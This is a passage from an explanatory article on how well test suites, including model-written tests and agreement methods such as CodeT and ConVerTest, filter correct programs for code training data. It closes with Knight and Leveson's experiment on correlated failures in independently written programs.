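The other audit covers CodeForces-CoTs, a training dataset that pairs Codeforces problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The tests missed known errors on half of its problems. Ma and colleagues also describe 84% of its test suites as flawed, but don't explain how this figure relates to the first. Even the lower figure is a concern for anyone who uses the tests to choose training programs for a model.

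### How many different tests a problem needs

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, use linear algebra to work out how many tests are worth keeping if most are redundant. They run known incorrect programs against a problem's official tests and record the results in a matrix, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Here is their example, with four programs and four tests.

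| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so it adds no new information about these programs. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns that cannot be calculated from one another in this way. The rank here is 3, and the columns for tests 1, 2 and 4 form such a set.

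A set of this size rejects every program that the full suite rejects. A program that passes every test in the set has a 0 in each of those tests' columns. Every other column is a combination of these, so the program has a 0 there too and passes the full suite. The rank is therefore an upper limit on the number of tests needed to reject the known wrong programs.

The smallest sufficient suite can be even smaller. In the example, tests 3 and 4 alone reject all four programs. They don't distinguish program A from program B, but filtering doesn't require that distinction.

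Luo and colleagues applied this to competition problems and released the result as TC-Bench, a benchmark for test-writing methods. It has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs. For each problem, they selected as many wrong programs as the rank of its matrix, about 11 on average. Most ranks were below 20 and a few approached 30. They dropped problems with a rank below 5, so the average excludes very simple ones.

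Eleven tests may still be too few for a training filter, because the calculation covers only programs people have already written and the existing official tests. A new model may write a program that fails only on test 3, which the reduced suite leaves out. It may also make a mistake that none of the official tests expose.

For each problem, TC-Bench selects a set of wrong programs whose failures overlap as little as possible. On 100 problems, tests from a model-written input generator rejected nearly 100% of all the wrong programs but only a little over 50% of the selected ones. Most wrong programs share a few common mistakes, so a suite can have a high average rejection rate while missing most of the rarer mistakes.

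### Inputs that target particular mistakes

HardTests, the dataset that He and colleagues built, shows which inputs make the difference. GPT-4o writes four types of input for it:

- Directly written inputs. The model writes ten small inputs that resemble the examples in the problem description.
- Random inputs. The model writes a Python function that draws values from the permitted ranges, and the pipeline runs it 20 times. This produces inputs far larger than the model could reliably write out itself.
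- Inputs for each kind of answer. If the answer is "Yes" or "No", for example, random inputs might nearly all lead to "No". The model then writes a separate function for each answer, in place of the general random one.
- Hacking inputs. The model thinks of flawed programs, such as a brute-force search, works out what would make them fail, and writes functions that generate those inputs.

One AtCoder problem describes a row of up to 100,000 squares of varying heights. A player may start anywhere and keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher, and the task is to find the most moves possible. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a program that starts from every square and moves right until the next square is higher. This program gives the right answer but takes too long in the worst case.

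The directly written inputs are too small to expose this. Large random inputs don't expose it either, because with random heights each walk ends after a step or two. GPT-4o's hacking inputs include a row of 100,000 steadily falling heights. On that row every walk continues to the end, so the walks take about five billion steps in total and the program exceeds the time limit.

The pipeline takes expected outputs from human reference solutions and keeps them only where two solutions largely agree. This check proved necessary when He and colleagues tried to generate tests for about 32,500 problems. They succeeded for 26,600. All the supposedly correct solutions were wrong for 6.6% of the problems, and the agreement check left no outputs for another 5.9%.

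The researchers then left out some of the input types and measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. The table gives the results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. "Random inputs" includes the inputs written for each kind of answer.

| Problem difficulty | Directly written inputs only | With random inputs | With hacking inputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 88.3% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
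| Level 2 | 44.4% | 53.2% | 95.0% |
| Level 3 | 29.0% | 62.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 4 and above | 8.0% | 47.7% | 55.9% |
| Average of the four groups | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% |

On the hardest problems, 92% of the programs that passed the directly written inputs were wrong. The full set of inputs reduced that to 44%, mostly because of the large random inputs. On level 2 problems, most of the improvement came from the hacking inputs. The figures for the hardest group are rough, since the published percentages are consistent with it having only about 20 correct programs, but the drop from 92% to 44% is too large for the small sample to explain.

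The better inputs rejected few additional correct programs. Average recall fell from 92.3% to 91.7%. For GPT-4o's programs, recall fell from 97.7% to 96.5%, while precision on the hardest problems rose from 47% to 82%.

The number of tests did not predict these results well. On a sample of 500 AtCoder problems, randomly removing 60% of the official tests reduced their precision by only 0.6%, while the same cut reduced the precision of HardTests, which averages 39 tests per problem, by 5.9%. The official suites contained many more redundant tests.

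Code coverage, a traditional measure of how much of a program the tests run, can mislead in a similar way. He and colleagues give the example of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A couple of easy pairs are enough to run every line. Two consecutive Fibonacci numbers run the same lines but force the algorithm to take as many steps as possible, making them a much tougher test of speed.

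On TC-Bench, the best combination of model and method that Luo and colleagues tried, Claude Sonnet 4 with HardTests, rejected only 63% of the selected wrong programs. A simpler method, in which the model writes generators for random inputs and edge cases, rejected 62% with the same model. TC-Bench may understate the value of HardTests, though, because all of the benchmark's wrong programs give wrong answers, while many hacking inputs are designed to catch slow programs.

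### Tests written against one program

The hacking inputs in HardTests target mistakes that a model predicts. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead have an AI agent attack an actual program. They took the idea from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it.

The agent reads the program and looks for weaknesses. It can run the program on small inputs to check a suspicion, or use Python to calculate whether a value would become too large or a loop would take too long. It then attacks the program by writing code that generates an input. If the attack fails, it can use the result to revise the input. An attack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. The agent never supplies the expected output, so it cannot make a correct program fail by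 miscalculating the answer.

Some programs compare long texts by their hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints. Two different texts occasionally have the same hash, and the program then treats them as equal. Adding more random tests would help little, because random inputs almost never contain such a pair. One part of the system instead calculates a matching pair mathematically. Only about 0.4% of submissions used hashes this way, but the calculated pairs made all of them fail.

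Shi and colleagues tried the agent on wrong programs that existing tests had accepted. With DeepSeek V3.2 as its model, the agent broke 64.8% of them, but only 23.8% when the model's extended reasoning was switched off. Even the best version therefore failed to break about a third of the wrong programs.

The researchers added the successful inputs to CodeContests+, an improved version of CodeContests, and tested the result on 2,000 problems. On problems with a single right answer, the tests accepted 3.7% of wrong programs, down from 14.3%, and still accepted about 96% of correct ones. By the precision formula, if a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the share of its accepted programs that are wrong would fall from 26% to 8%. If it solves the problem only 3% of the time, most of its accepted programs would still be wrong, though the share would fall from 83% to 55%.

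The improvement might be smaller for a new model than these calculations suggest. The agent wrote its inputs to break programs from the same collection that the researchers used to measure the improvement, and another model's mistakes may need different inputs. When the researchers applied the new tests to current models, the scores fell only slightly. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its previously accepted programs were wrong. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its previously accepted programs were wrong.

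### When generated tests reject correct programs

Competition problems state what the input may contain, and a correct program can rely on it. One Codeforces problem gives two limits and asks for two different numbers between them, one of which divides the other. It guarantees that such a pair exists, so a correct program can print the lower limit and its double. If a test generator ignores this guarantee and produces the limits 7 and 10, the program prints 7 and 14 and fails, although no valid answer exists.

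Shi and colleagues checked the inputs of four datasets for violations of this kind.

| Dataset | Tests with invalid inputs |
|---|---|
| CodeContests | 28.6% |
| TACO | 18.2% |
| HardTests | 2.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 0.3% |

The share of invalid inputs in CodeContests is high even though the AlphaCode team kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. Many programs will give the same output even for an input that breaks the problem's rules, so agreement does not show that the input is valid. HardTests has fewer invalid inputs because GPT-4o also writes a validator for each problem, a function that checks every input against the stated rules.

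Validators can be wrong too. CodeHacker's agent tests each validator with invalid inputs it should reject and unusual valid inputs it should accept, then corrects the validator. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where checking a guarantee is difficult.

Invalid inputs can also make a weak suite look stronger by causing wrong programs to fail for irrelevant reasons. When Shi and colleagues removed the remaining invalid inputs from CodeContests+, its rejection rate for wrong programs fell from 82.18% to 82.08% on problems that accept several answers. The effect was tiny because so few invalid inputs were left, but it could be much larger in a dataset such as CodeContests. An extreme case is AFL++, a tool that randomly changes inputs to find crashes. In a small trial by He and colleagues, it produced so many invalid inputs that its tests accepted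 only 30% of the correct programs.

A test with a valid input can still reject a correct program if it compares outputs too strictly. In one AtCoder exercise, a program divides two numbers, and its answer may be off by up to 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places failed TACO's test, which required the exact text of the reference output. Across the four difficulty groups, TACO's tests accepted an average of 75% of GPT-4o's correct programs, compared with 96% for HardTests. About a quarter of the problems in HardTests have their own comparison function, which allows for rounding or for answers in a different order.

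Very large inputs cause a similar problem with time limits. One correct program failed a test by He and colleagues because it ran slightly too slowly on their computers. Checking new tests against more reference solutions does not necessarily solve this. Luo and colleagues found that they were discarding valid tests because slow but correct solutions timed out on demanding inputs. They now check each test with eight solutions chosen from the fastest 20%. This keeps the demanding inputs, but a filter that uses them may reject correct programs slower than those eight.

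## How does a filter work when the model writes the tests as well?

Self-written tests let a developer filter programs without a reference solution or official tests. In the simplest scheme, the model reads the problem description and writes a program and a few unit tests. The program enters the training data if it passes all of them.

The expected outputs in these tests are the model's own predictions. Suppose that 70% of them are right and that the mistakes are independent. A correct program passes a suite of five tests only if all five expected outputs are right, and the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 17%. With ten tests, the chance falls to 3%. Adding tests makes the filter stricter on wrong programs, but when the expected outputs come from the model rather than a reference solution, the filter also rejects nearly all the correct ones.

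The programs that pass a faulty test suite are a bigger problem. If each input has a single right answer, one wrong expected output rejects every correct program, so only programs that produce the same wrong output can pass.

### Why expected outputs are hard to predict

*DuET* (2026), a paper on predicting test outputs, starts from the observation that a correct program makes the task trivial, because running it on the input gives the answer. Without one, the model can write its own program from the description and run that instead:

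predicted output = e(g(d), i)

The model predicts a test's expected output by writing a program from the problem description, which a computer then runs on the test input. The prediction is right only if the program is right on that input, so writing the test is as hard as solving the problem for that input. If the model's program for the test is the same as the program being tested, the tested program will pass even if it is wrong.

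The model can also work out the output by reasoning, without running anything. This is sometimes easier than programming, since someone who knows no sorting algorithm can still see that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. It can also be much harder. A few lines of code can add up the first thousand prime numbers, but a model reasoning through the sum could make a mistake at any of thousands of steps. *DuET* combines the two approaches by running generated code, having the model trace an outline of a solution without running it, and taking a weighted vote over the resulting outputs.

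### How many model-written tests are wrong

An often-quoted figure is that 34–62% of model-written unit tests are invalid. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models invent plausible but incorrect code. The figure comes from *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 and five open models wrote tests for 778 methods from 17 Java projects.

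In that study, "invalid" means that the test does not compile. The most common fault, found in 31% of the invalid tests, was an undefined name. A Java compiler rejects such a test before it can run, so the test wastes some computing time but can't let a wrong program through. The 34–62% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often models predict the wrong output.

Taherkhani and colleagues measured how often model-written tests are valid, which is closer to what matters for a filter. The models wrote Python tests from the problem description alone, and a test counted as valid if the reference solution passed it. The table shows the share of valid tests when a model wrote each test in one step. BigCodeBench-Hard is a set of tasks that use many software libraries, and LBPP is a set of 161 handwritten problems.

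| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (12 billion parameters) | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 70% |

These three models are from 2025, and the strongest current ones may do better. Even so, a filter that required a program to pass every test would have worked badly with any of them.

The researchers also classified the causes of 100 invalid tests. In 28% of them, the test checked for something the description didn't require. For example, a test might require a function to rearrange the original list when the description only calls for a sorted list. Another 15% had the function's logic wrong, 12% had an edge case wrong, and 19% called functions incorrectly. The rest came from unclear descriptions, forbidden inputs or the wrong output format.

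These faults differ in how much they harm a filter. A test that calls a nonexistent function will crash for every program, so it can't favour a wrong one. Misunderstandings of the task are more harmful because a program by the same model may contain the same misunderstanding. Unrequested behaviour, misread logic and mistaken edge cases make up 55% of the sample.

### CodeT: choosing programs by agreement

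Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proposed a way to use unreliable tests. Their method looks for programs that agree with many tests and also with each other. They designed it to choose one answer from many attempts, but a developer could use the same choice to select training data. It has five steps:

1. The model writes many programs for a problem, 100 in the experiments on HumanEval and MBPP.
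2. The same model writes tests. Its prompt contains the description, an empty function and the word "assert", which begins a Python test, and the model continues from there. CodeT keeps up to five tests from each of 100 attempts, so a problem can have 500.
3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT picks any program from the group with the highest score.

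Suppose the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore picks one of the first two programs.

The method assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples, and that wrong programs are wrong in different ways, so they rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. If both assumptions hold, a large group of programs that passes many tests is probably correct.

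A HumanEval problem shows how this can keep a correct program despite bad tests. The task is to check whether every number in a list is below a limit. Of the programs written by code-cushman-001, an early OpenAI coding model, 61 were correct and passed 218 tests. Another 30 wrongly treated a number equal to the limit as below it, so they returned True for the list [1, 2, 3] and the limit 3. These programs passed 226 tests.

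A correct program fails only tests that have a wrong expected output. The 30 wrong programs pass 226 tests and the 61 correct ones pass 218, so at least eight tests must contain the same mistake as the wrong programs. Choosing the program that passes the most tests would have picked a wrong one. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The correct group wins because it has more programs, scoring 61 × 218 = 13,298 points against 30 × 226 = 6,780 for the wrong group.

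### When the wrong programs win

The same multiplication can favour a mistake that many programs share. If five wrong programs pass six tests, they score 30 and outrank three correct programs that pass seven tests and score 21.

The filter favored wrong programs on a HumanEval problem that asks whether the length of a string is a prime number. Twenty programs wrongly answered True for a string of length one and passed 205 tests, while nine correct programs passed 222. Most of the relevant tests seem to have been right, but each group's score was its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests passed, so the larger, wrong group won by 4,100 to 1,998.

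The tests also didn't help on another problem, which asks for the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Sixteen programs used a rule from the better-known task of finding the largest sum. On [-1, -2] they return -2, while the right answer is -3, the sum of both numbers. These programs passed 102 of the model's tests, and the seven correct programs passed 96. Since there were more wrong programs than correct ones and they also passed more tests, giving more weight to the tests could not have changed the result.

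Chen and colleagues gave the tests more weight in their experiments by multiplying the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs. The table shows the scores from both formulas for four of their published cases, with the correct group's score first.

| Task | Correct programs × tests | Wrong programs × tests | Plain scores | Scores with square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers below a limit | 61 × 218 | 30 × 226 | 13,298 to 6,780 | 1,703 to 1,238 |
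| Remove the vowels from a text | 31 × 170 | 41 × 147 | 5,270 to 6,027 | 947 to 941 |
| Prime string length | 9 × 222 | 20 × 205 | 1,998 to 4,100 | 666 to 917 |
| Smallest sum of a run | 7 × 96 | 16 × 102 | 672 to 1,632 | 254 to 408 |

The square root changes the winner only in the vowel task, where the wrong programs failed to handle capital letters, and the margin there is less than 1%. Both formulas measure agreement, so a high score is evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that wrong programs and wrong tests disagree with each other.

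### How much agreement helps

CodeT still improved the results considerably. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that each of three OpenAI models solved with a single submitted program. In the first column of results, the model wrote one program with randomness switched off. The other columns show the results of different ways of choosing from 100 programs.

| Model | No selection | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT |
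|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 29.9% | 41.2% | 44.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 44.4% | 50.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 65.8% |

Choosing the programs that passed the most self-written tests helped only the strongest model, which also wrote the most accurate tests. For the two weaker models, it was worse than not selecting at all. Combining the tests with the size of the group worked best for all three.

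Better tests from another model also helped. With tests by code-davinci-002, the result for code-cushman-001 rose from 44.5% to 47.1%. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, improved from 36.7% to 47.7%. Part of CodeGen's gain may come from having more tests, because it had produced only about 56 usable tests per problem for itself, compared with 391 by code-davinci-002.

On 53 of the 164 problems, code-cushman-001 wrote at least one correct program but CodeT chose a wrong one. Chen and colleagues put about 20% of these failures down to unclear descriptions, missed edge cases and missing import statements. They attributed the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem, which tends to lead to the same mistake in both its programs and its tests.

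CodeT helped much less on hard problems. It raised the success rate of code-davinci-002 from 1.8% to 2.2% on the competition problems in APPS, and from 0.7% to 2.1% on CodeContests. CodeT always chooses a program, so if it were used as a training filter that kept one program per problem, 34% of the programs it kept would be wrong on HumanEval and 98% on CodeContests. The HumanEval figure is probably too low, because it relies on the benchmark's original tests. A developer could keep only the programs with high scores, but a group of programs that share a mistake can also score highly.

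A single trusted test can filter programs better than hundreds of self-written ones. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added one official example to each problem description. On CodeContests, CodeT then solved 3.2% of the problems, while choosing at random from the programs that passed the official example solved 9.9%. Using CodeT to choose from those programs solved 9.6%, so the self-written tests added nothing. They were more useful on the introductory problems in APPS, where filtering with the official example alone solved 43.6%, CodeT alone 47.3% and the two together 49.6%.

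The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes CodeT in its comparison, with up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+ and up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are longer and tests take more compute to write.

### Using agreement to clean up the tests

If the program that CodeT chooses is probably correct, it can serve as a reference solution for finding wrong tests. Taherkhani and colleagues built ConVerTest on this idea.

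In ConVerTest, the model first writes test inputs without expected outputs. It then completes each test several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version, because a test for a given input has one right answer and repeated attempts should converge on it. Separately, the model drafts several programs and revises each one by writing and answering questions about it. ConVerTest runs all the programs on all the tests and scores the groups with CodeT's square-root formula. A program from the highest-scoring group becomes the stand-in reference solution, and ConVerTest discards every test that this program fails.

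After the last step, 84–91% of the remaining tests were valid, depending on the model and benchmark, up from 51–77% before it. The last step also kept 89–96% of the valid tests. Filtering by agreement produces much of the improvement even without the more careful writing. When the models wrote programs and tests in one step each on LBPP, this filtering raised the share of valid tests from 38% to 76% for Gemma, from 54% to 89% for Qwen3-Coder, and from 70% to 80% for GPT-5-mini.

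The remaining 9–16% are more worrying than such a small share would usually be, because the chosen program passes every test that survives. The reference solution fails any invalid test, so when one survives, it and the chosen program agree on an answer that the reference solution contradicts. Some of these cases may come from unclear descriptions that allow several answers. The others are shared errors, where ConVerTest has thrown out the tests that would have exposed the mistake and kept those that repeat it. Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when several wrong results are consistent with one another.

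### Bugs that valid tests miss

Taherkhani and colleagues measured how well ConVerTest's final suites catch bugs by making small artificial changes to the reference solutions and counting how many of these changes the suites detected. The share ranged from 55% for Gemma to 85% for Qwen3-Coder, both on LBPP.

Ma and colleagues studied real bugs in wrong programs they had collected from people's attempts at competition problems. They had three open models write 50 complete tests per problem, including the expected outputs, and checked the tests against a correct solution. Few of the tests were valid. The suites often rejected less than 60% of the wrong programs, and generally rejected every known wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. On AtCoder, they rejected every known wrong program on 11.3% of the problems, compared with 23.4% when the model wrote only the inputs and a correct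 solution computed the outputs.

The models' own programs passed these tests easily. On AtCoder problems with official tests, the programs scored much higher on the self-written tests than on the official ones. Ma and colleagues see this as a sign that the tests have the same blind spots as the programs. Weak tests would also produce such a gap, so the comparison alone can't show that the blind spots are shared.

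*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that tests written by newer models repeatedly miss certain inputs. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote test files for 895 complex Java functions, each using four prompting methods, for a total of 14,320 files. The models could read the code they were testing, and the researchers treated that code as correct.

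About 72% of the files were usable. Another 623, or about 4% of all files, failed because of a wrong expected result. This is far below the share of invalid tests that Taherkhani and colleagues found, but the comparison is of limited use for self-improvement because a model that can read correct code can work out the expected result from it, and a training loop with nothing trusted to check against has no such code.

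Shi, Luo and colleagues then checked whether the usable files contained the inputs needed to test each function. For true-or-false parameters, the tests covered each value about 93% of the time. They covered negative numbers in only 23.8% of relevant cases, null (Java's marker for a missing value) in 34.8%, and empty texts or lists in 38.8%. The real figures may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs.

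The tests also tended not to check error handling. When the researchers deleted the contents of a code block that handles an error, the tests detected the change only about 10% of the time. When they deleted the contents of the fallback branch in a function that chooses between several listed cases, the tests detected it 31% of the time.

Better prompting narrows some of these gaps. GPT-5.4 covered null in 33% of the relevant cases when it wrote the tests directly, and in 66% when it wrote a plan first. It covered negative numbers less often, in 43% of the relevant cases even with a plan.

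### Training on puzzles with built-in checks

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, trained models on problems that the models had made up. They avoided predicted outputs by using programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short program that checks a proposed answer and returns True or False. One of the generated puzzles reads, in essence:

def f(c): return c + 50000 == 174653

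The model has to write a program whose output makes f return True. Here the program can return 174653 − 50000, so the model can write the check without having to predict the answer.

A puzzle's check is also the complete statement of the task, so any answer that makes it return True is correct, whatever the model intended. This avoids a problem with tasks described in English, where a model can misread the description and write a test that repeats the mistake.

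The training loop started from 155 human-written puzzles and worked as follows:

1. The model reads a random selection of these puzzles and writes new ones in the same style. The researchers discard duplicates, puzzles that are not valid Python and puzzles with trivial answers. If the answer is a whole number, for instance, it must not lie between −10 and 100. About half of the puzzles drop out at this stage.
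2. The model makes 128 attempts to solve each remaining puzzle.
3. A computer runs the attempts and discards those that fail the check or take longer than a second. At most eight solutions per puzzle remain, with preference for the shortest.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the puzzles and their solutions.

The main experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Each model went through the loop twice and produced a million puzzle-solution pairs in the second round. OpenAI's larger Codex model also produced a million pairs, but the researchers could not fine-tune it, so they used its pairs to train GPT-Neo. The table shows how many of 228 human-written test puzzles the largest GPT-Neo model solved within 100 attempts.

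| Training data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Checked solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| GPT-Neo's own puzzles, checked solutions | 20.6% |
| Codex's puzzles, unchecked solutions | 21.5% |
| Codex's puzzles, checked solutions | 38.2% |

GPT-Neo nearly tripled its score by training on its own checked data. The two Codex rows show the filter's effect, because the same model wrote both sets and each contained a million pairs. Checking the solutions raised the score by almost 17 percentage points. Unchecked data still helped GPT-Neo a great deal, even though it included wrong solutions. The experiment compares an exact filter with no filter, and does not cover the common case of a filter that removes most wrong programs but lets some through.

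The check is exact, but it applies only to the particular values in the puzzle, so a program that just returned 124653 would pass the example above. A solution can therefore be correct for the puzzle without containing a method that works for other numbers.

Most programming work also begins with a request in ordinary language, which someone has to turn into a check. If the model does this, it can misinterpret the request, just as it can when writing unit tests. Systems that work from descriptions in ordinary language, including RLAnything, still have to ask a model for the expected outputs.

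## Do a model's programs and its tests make the same mistakes?

In the CodeT experiments, a model's programs and tests sometimes made the same mistake. On the smallest-sum problem, the wrong programs passed more of the model's tests than the correct ones did, so some of those tests must have contained the same mistake. How often this happens is harder to establish, because a weak test suite lets wrong programs through even if its author would never have made the same mistakes.

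A model that reads a program before writing tests for it can copy the program's errors into the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code catch fewer faults than tests written independently. Writing tests from the description alone removes that risk, but the same model still interprets the description for both the program and the tests, and could misread it the same way both times. It can also invent requirements. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), GPT-4.1's tests asserted invented behaviour about as often when the model saw only the documentation (16.5%) as when it saw the code (17.4%).

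### A misread task and a forgotten case

A model can make the same mistake in its program and its test if it misreads the task. One MBPP exercise asks for the first repeated character in a string, which could mean the character whose repeat comes first or the earliest character that occurs again later. Both readings give "a" for "abcabc", but for "abba" the first gives "b" and the second gives "a". If the first reading is correct and the model uses the second for both its program and its test, the program returns "a" for "abba" and passes, while a correct program would fail.

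The model could also forget that some strings, such as "abc", have no repeated character. Its program might crash on these strings, and its test suite might not include any. If every expected output in the suite is right, the suite will accept all correct programs, but it will also accept the one that crashes.

The two errors need different fixes. Running a reference solution on the model's inputs would correct the expected output for "abba", but it would not add the missing input "abc". Another model's inputs might include "abc", but its expected outputs will be wrong too if it misreads the task in the same way.

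### How correlation weakens the filter

A simple calculation shows how much a shared misreading matters. Let m be the chance that the model misreads a problem's description when it writes the program, and assume the chance is the same when it writes the tests. Assume that there is only one possible misreading, that all the tests for a problem follow the same reading, and that they always reject a program that follows the other one. Let r be the correlation between misreading the description for the program and misreading it for the tests. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together.

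The chance that two events both happen is the product of their separate chances plus their covariance, which here is r·m(1 − m). This gives

both misread = m² + r·m(1 − m)

both right = (1 − m)² + r·m(1 − m)

The filter accepts the program in either case. The table shows the results for m = 0.2, meaning 20% of programs are wrong before filtering.

| Correlation (r) | Both right | Both misread | Programs accepted | Wrong share among accepted | Acceptance rate of wrong programs |
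|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 6% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 14% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

If errors in the programs and tests are independent, the filter reduces the share of wrong programs from 20% to 6%. At a correlation of 0.5 it reduces the share only to 14%, and at a correlation of 1 it removes nothing. As the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the share of programs that pass rises from 68% to 100%, so judging the filter by its pass rate would make it look best when it removes nothing.

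A developer without trusted tests sees only the share of programs that pass. If a model misread 10% of tasks when writing programs and, independently, 10% when writing tests, 82% of its programs would pass, and about 1% of those would be wrong. The middle row of the table has almost the same pass rate, but 14% of the passing programs there are wrong.

Even when errors in programs and tests are independent, the filter can fail on hard problems. If the model misreads a description half the time, the program and the tests are both right in 25% of cases and both wrong in another 25%. Half of the accepted programs are then wrong, the same as without a filter. At m = 0.6, 69% of the accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 60% before filtering. These results are pessimistic because they assume that each description can be misread in only one way. With four equally likely misreadings, two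 independent mistakes would match only a quarter of the time, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong in the first row of the table would fall from 6% to 1.5%.

Forgotten cases require a slightly different calculation, because a suite that omits a case still accepts correct programs. Suppose the program mishandles a special case 20% of the time and the suite omits that case 20% of the time. If the two errors are independent, then out of 100 programs the filter accepts 80 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. If their correlation is 0.5, it accepts 80 correct ones and 12 wrong ones.

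A weaker suite can produce the same result without any correlation. If the suite omits the case 60% of the time, independently of the program, it also accepts 80 correct programs and 12 wrong ones. So you can't tell from the number of wrong programs that pass whether the model's code and tests miss the same cases or the tests are just poor.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other by running both on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever the versions agreed. This saves the work of finding expected outputs, but it is safe only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake.

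In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether programs written independently also fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and produced 241 true-or-false results.

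Each student received 15 examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each student got a different set of tests, because a shared set could have removed the faults that the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

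The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To find out whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the programs' failure rates, the chance that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the chance that no program fails on an input and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would give about 126 such inputs in a million. The experiment produced 1,255, which is about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Eight programs failed on two of the inputs.

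Programmers at separate locations still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. In another part of the task, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle they formed. That angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the order of the points. These programmers had never discussed the task, but they all forgot one of the two cases.

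One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which can make programs fail together even if their programmers don't think alike. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails only on a random tenth of those, or 0.1% of all inputs. If these failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 100 in a million, because both programs' failures fall within the same difficult 1%.

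Knight and Leveson suggested that debugging and testing leave a higher proportion of shared faults, because they catch one person's slips more easily than common misconceptions. A training filter could concentrate shared errors in the same way, since it rejects wrong programs that disagree with the tests and keeps those that make the same mistakes.

### The dispute over independence

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the experiment had used students, a short specification and a casual development process, and so had not tested N-version programming as UCLA practised it. In their own study of six versions of a flight-control program, only one pair of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted was identical.

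In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. The Virginia and Irvine programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

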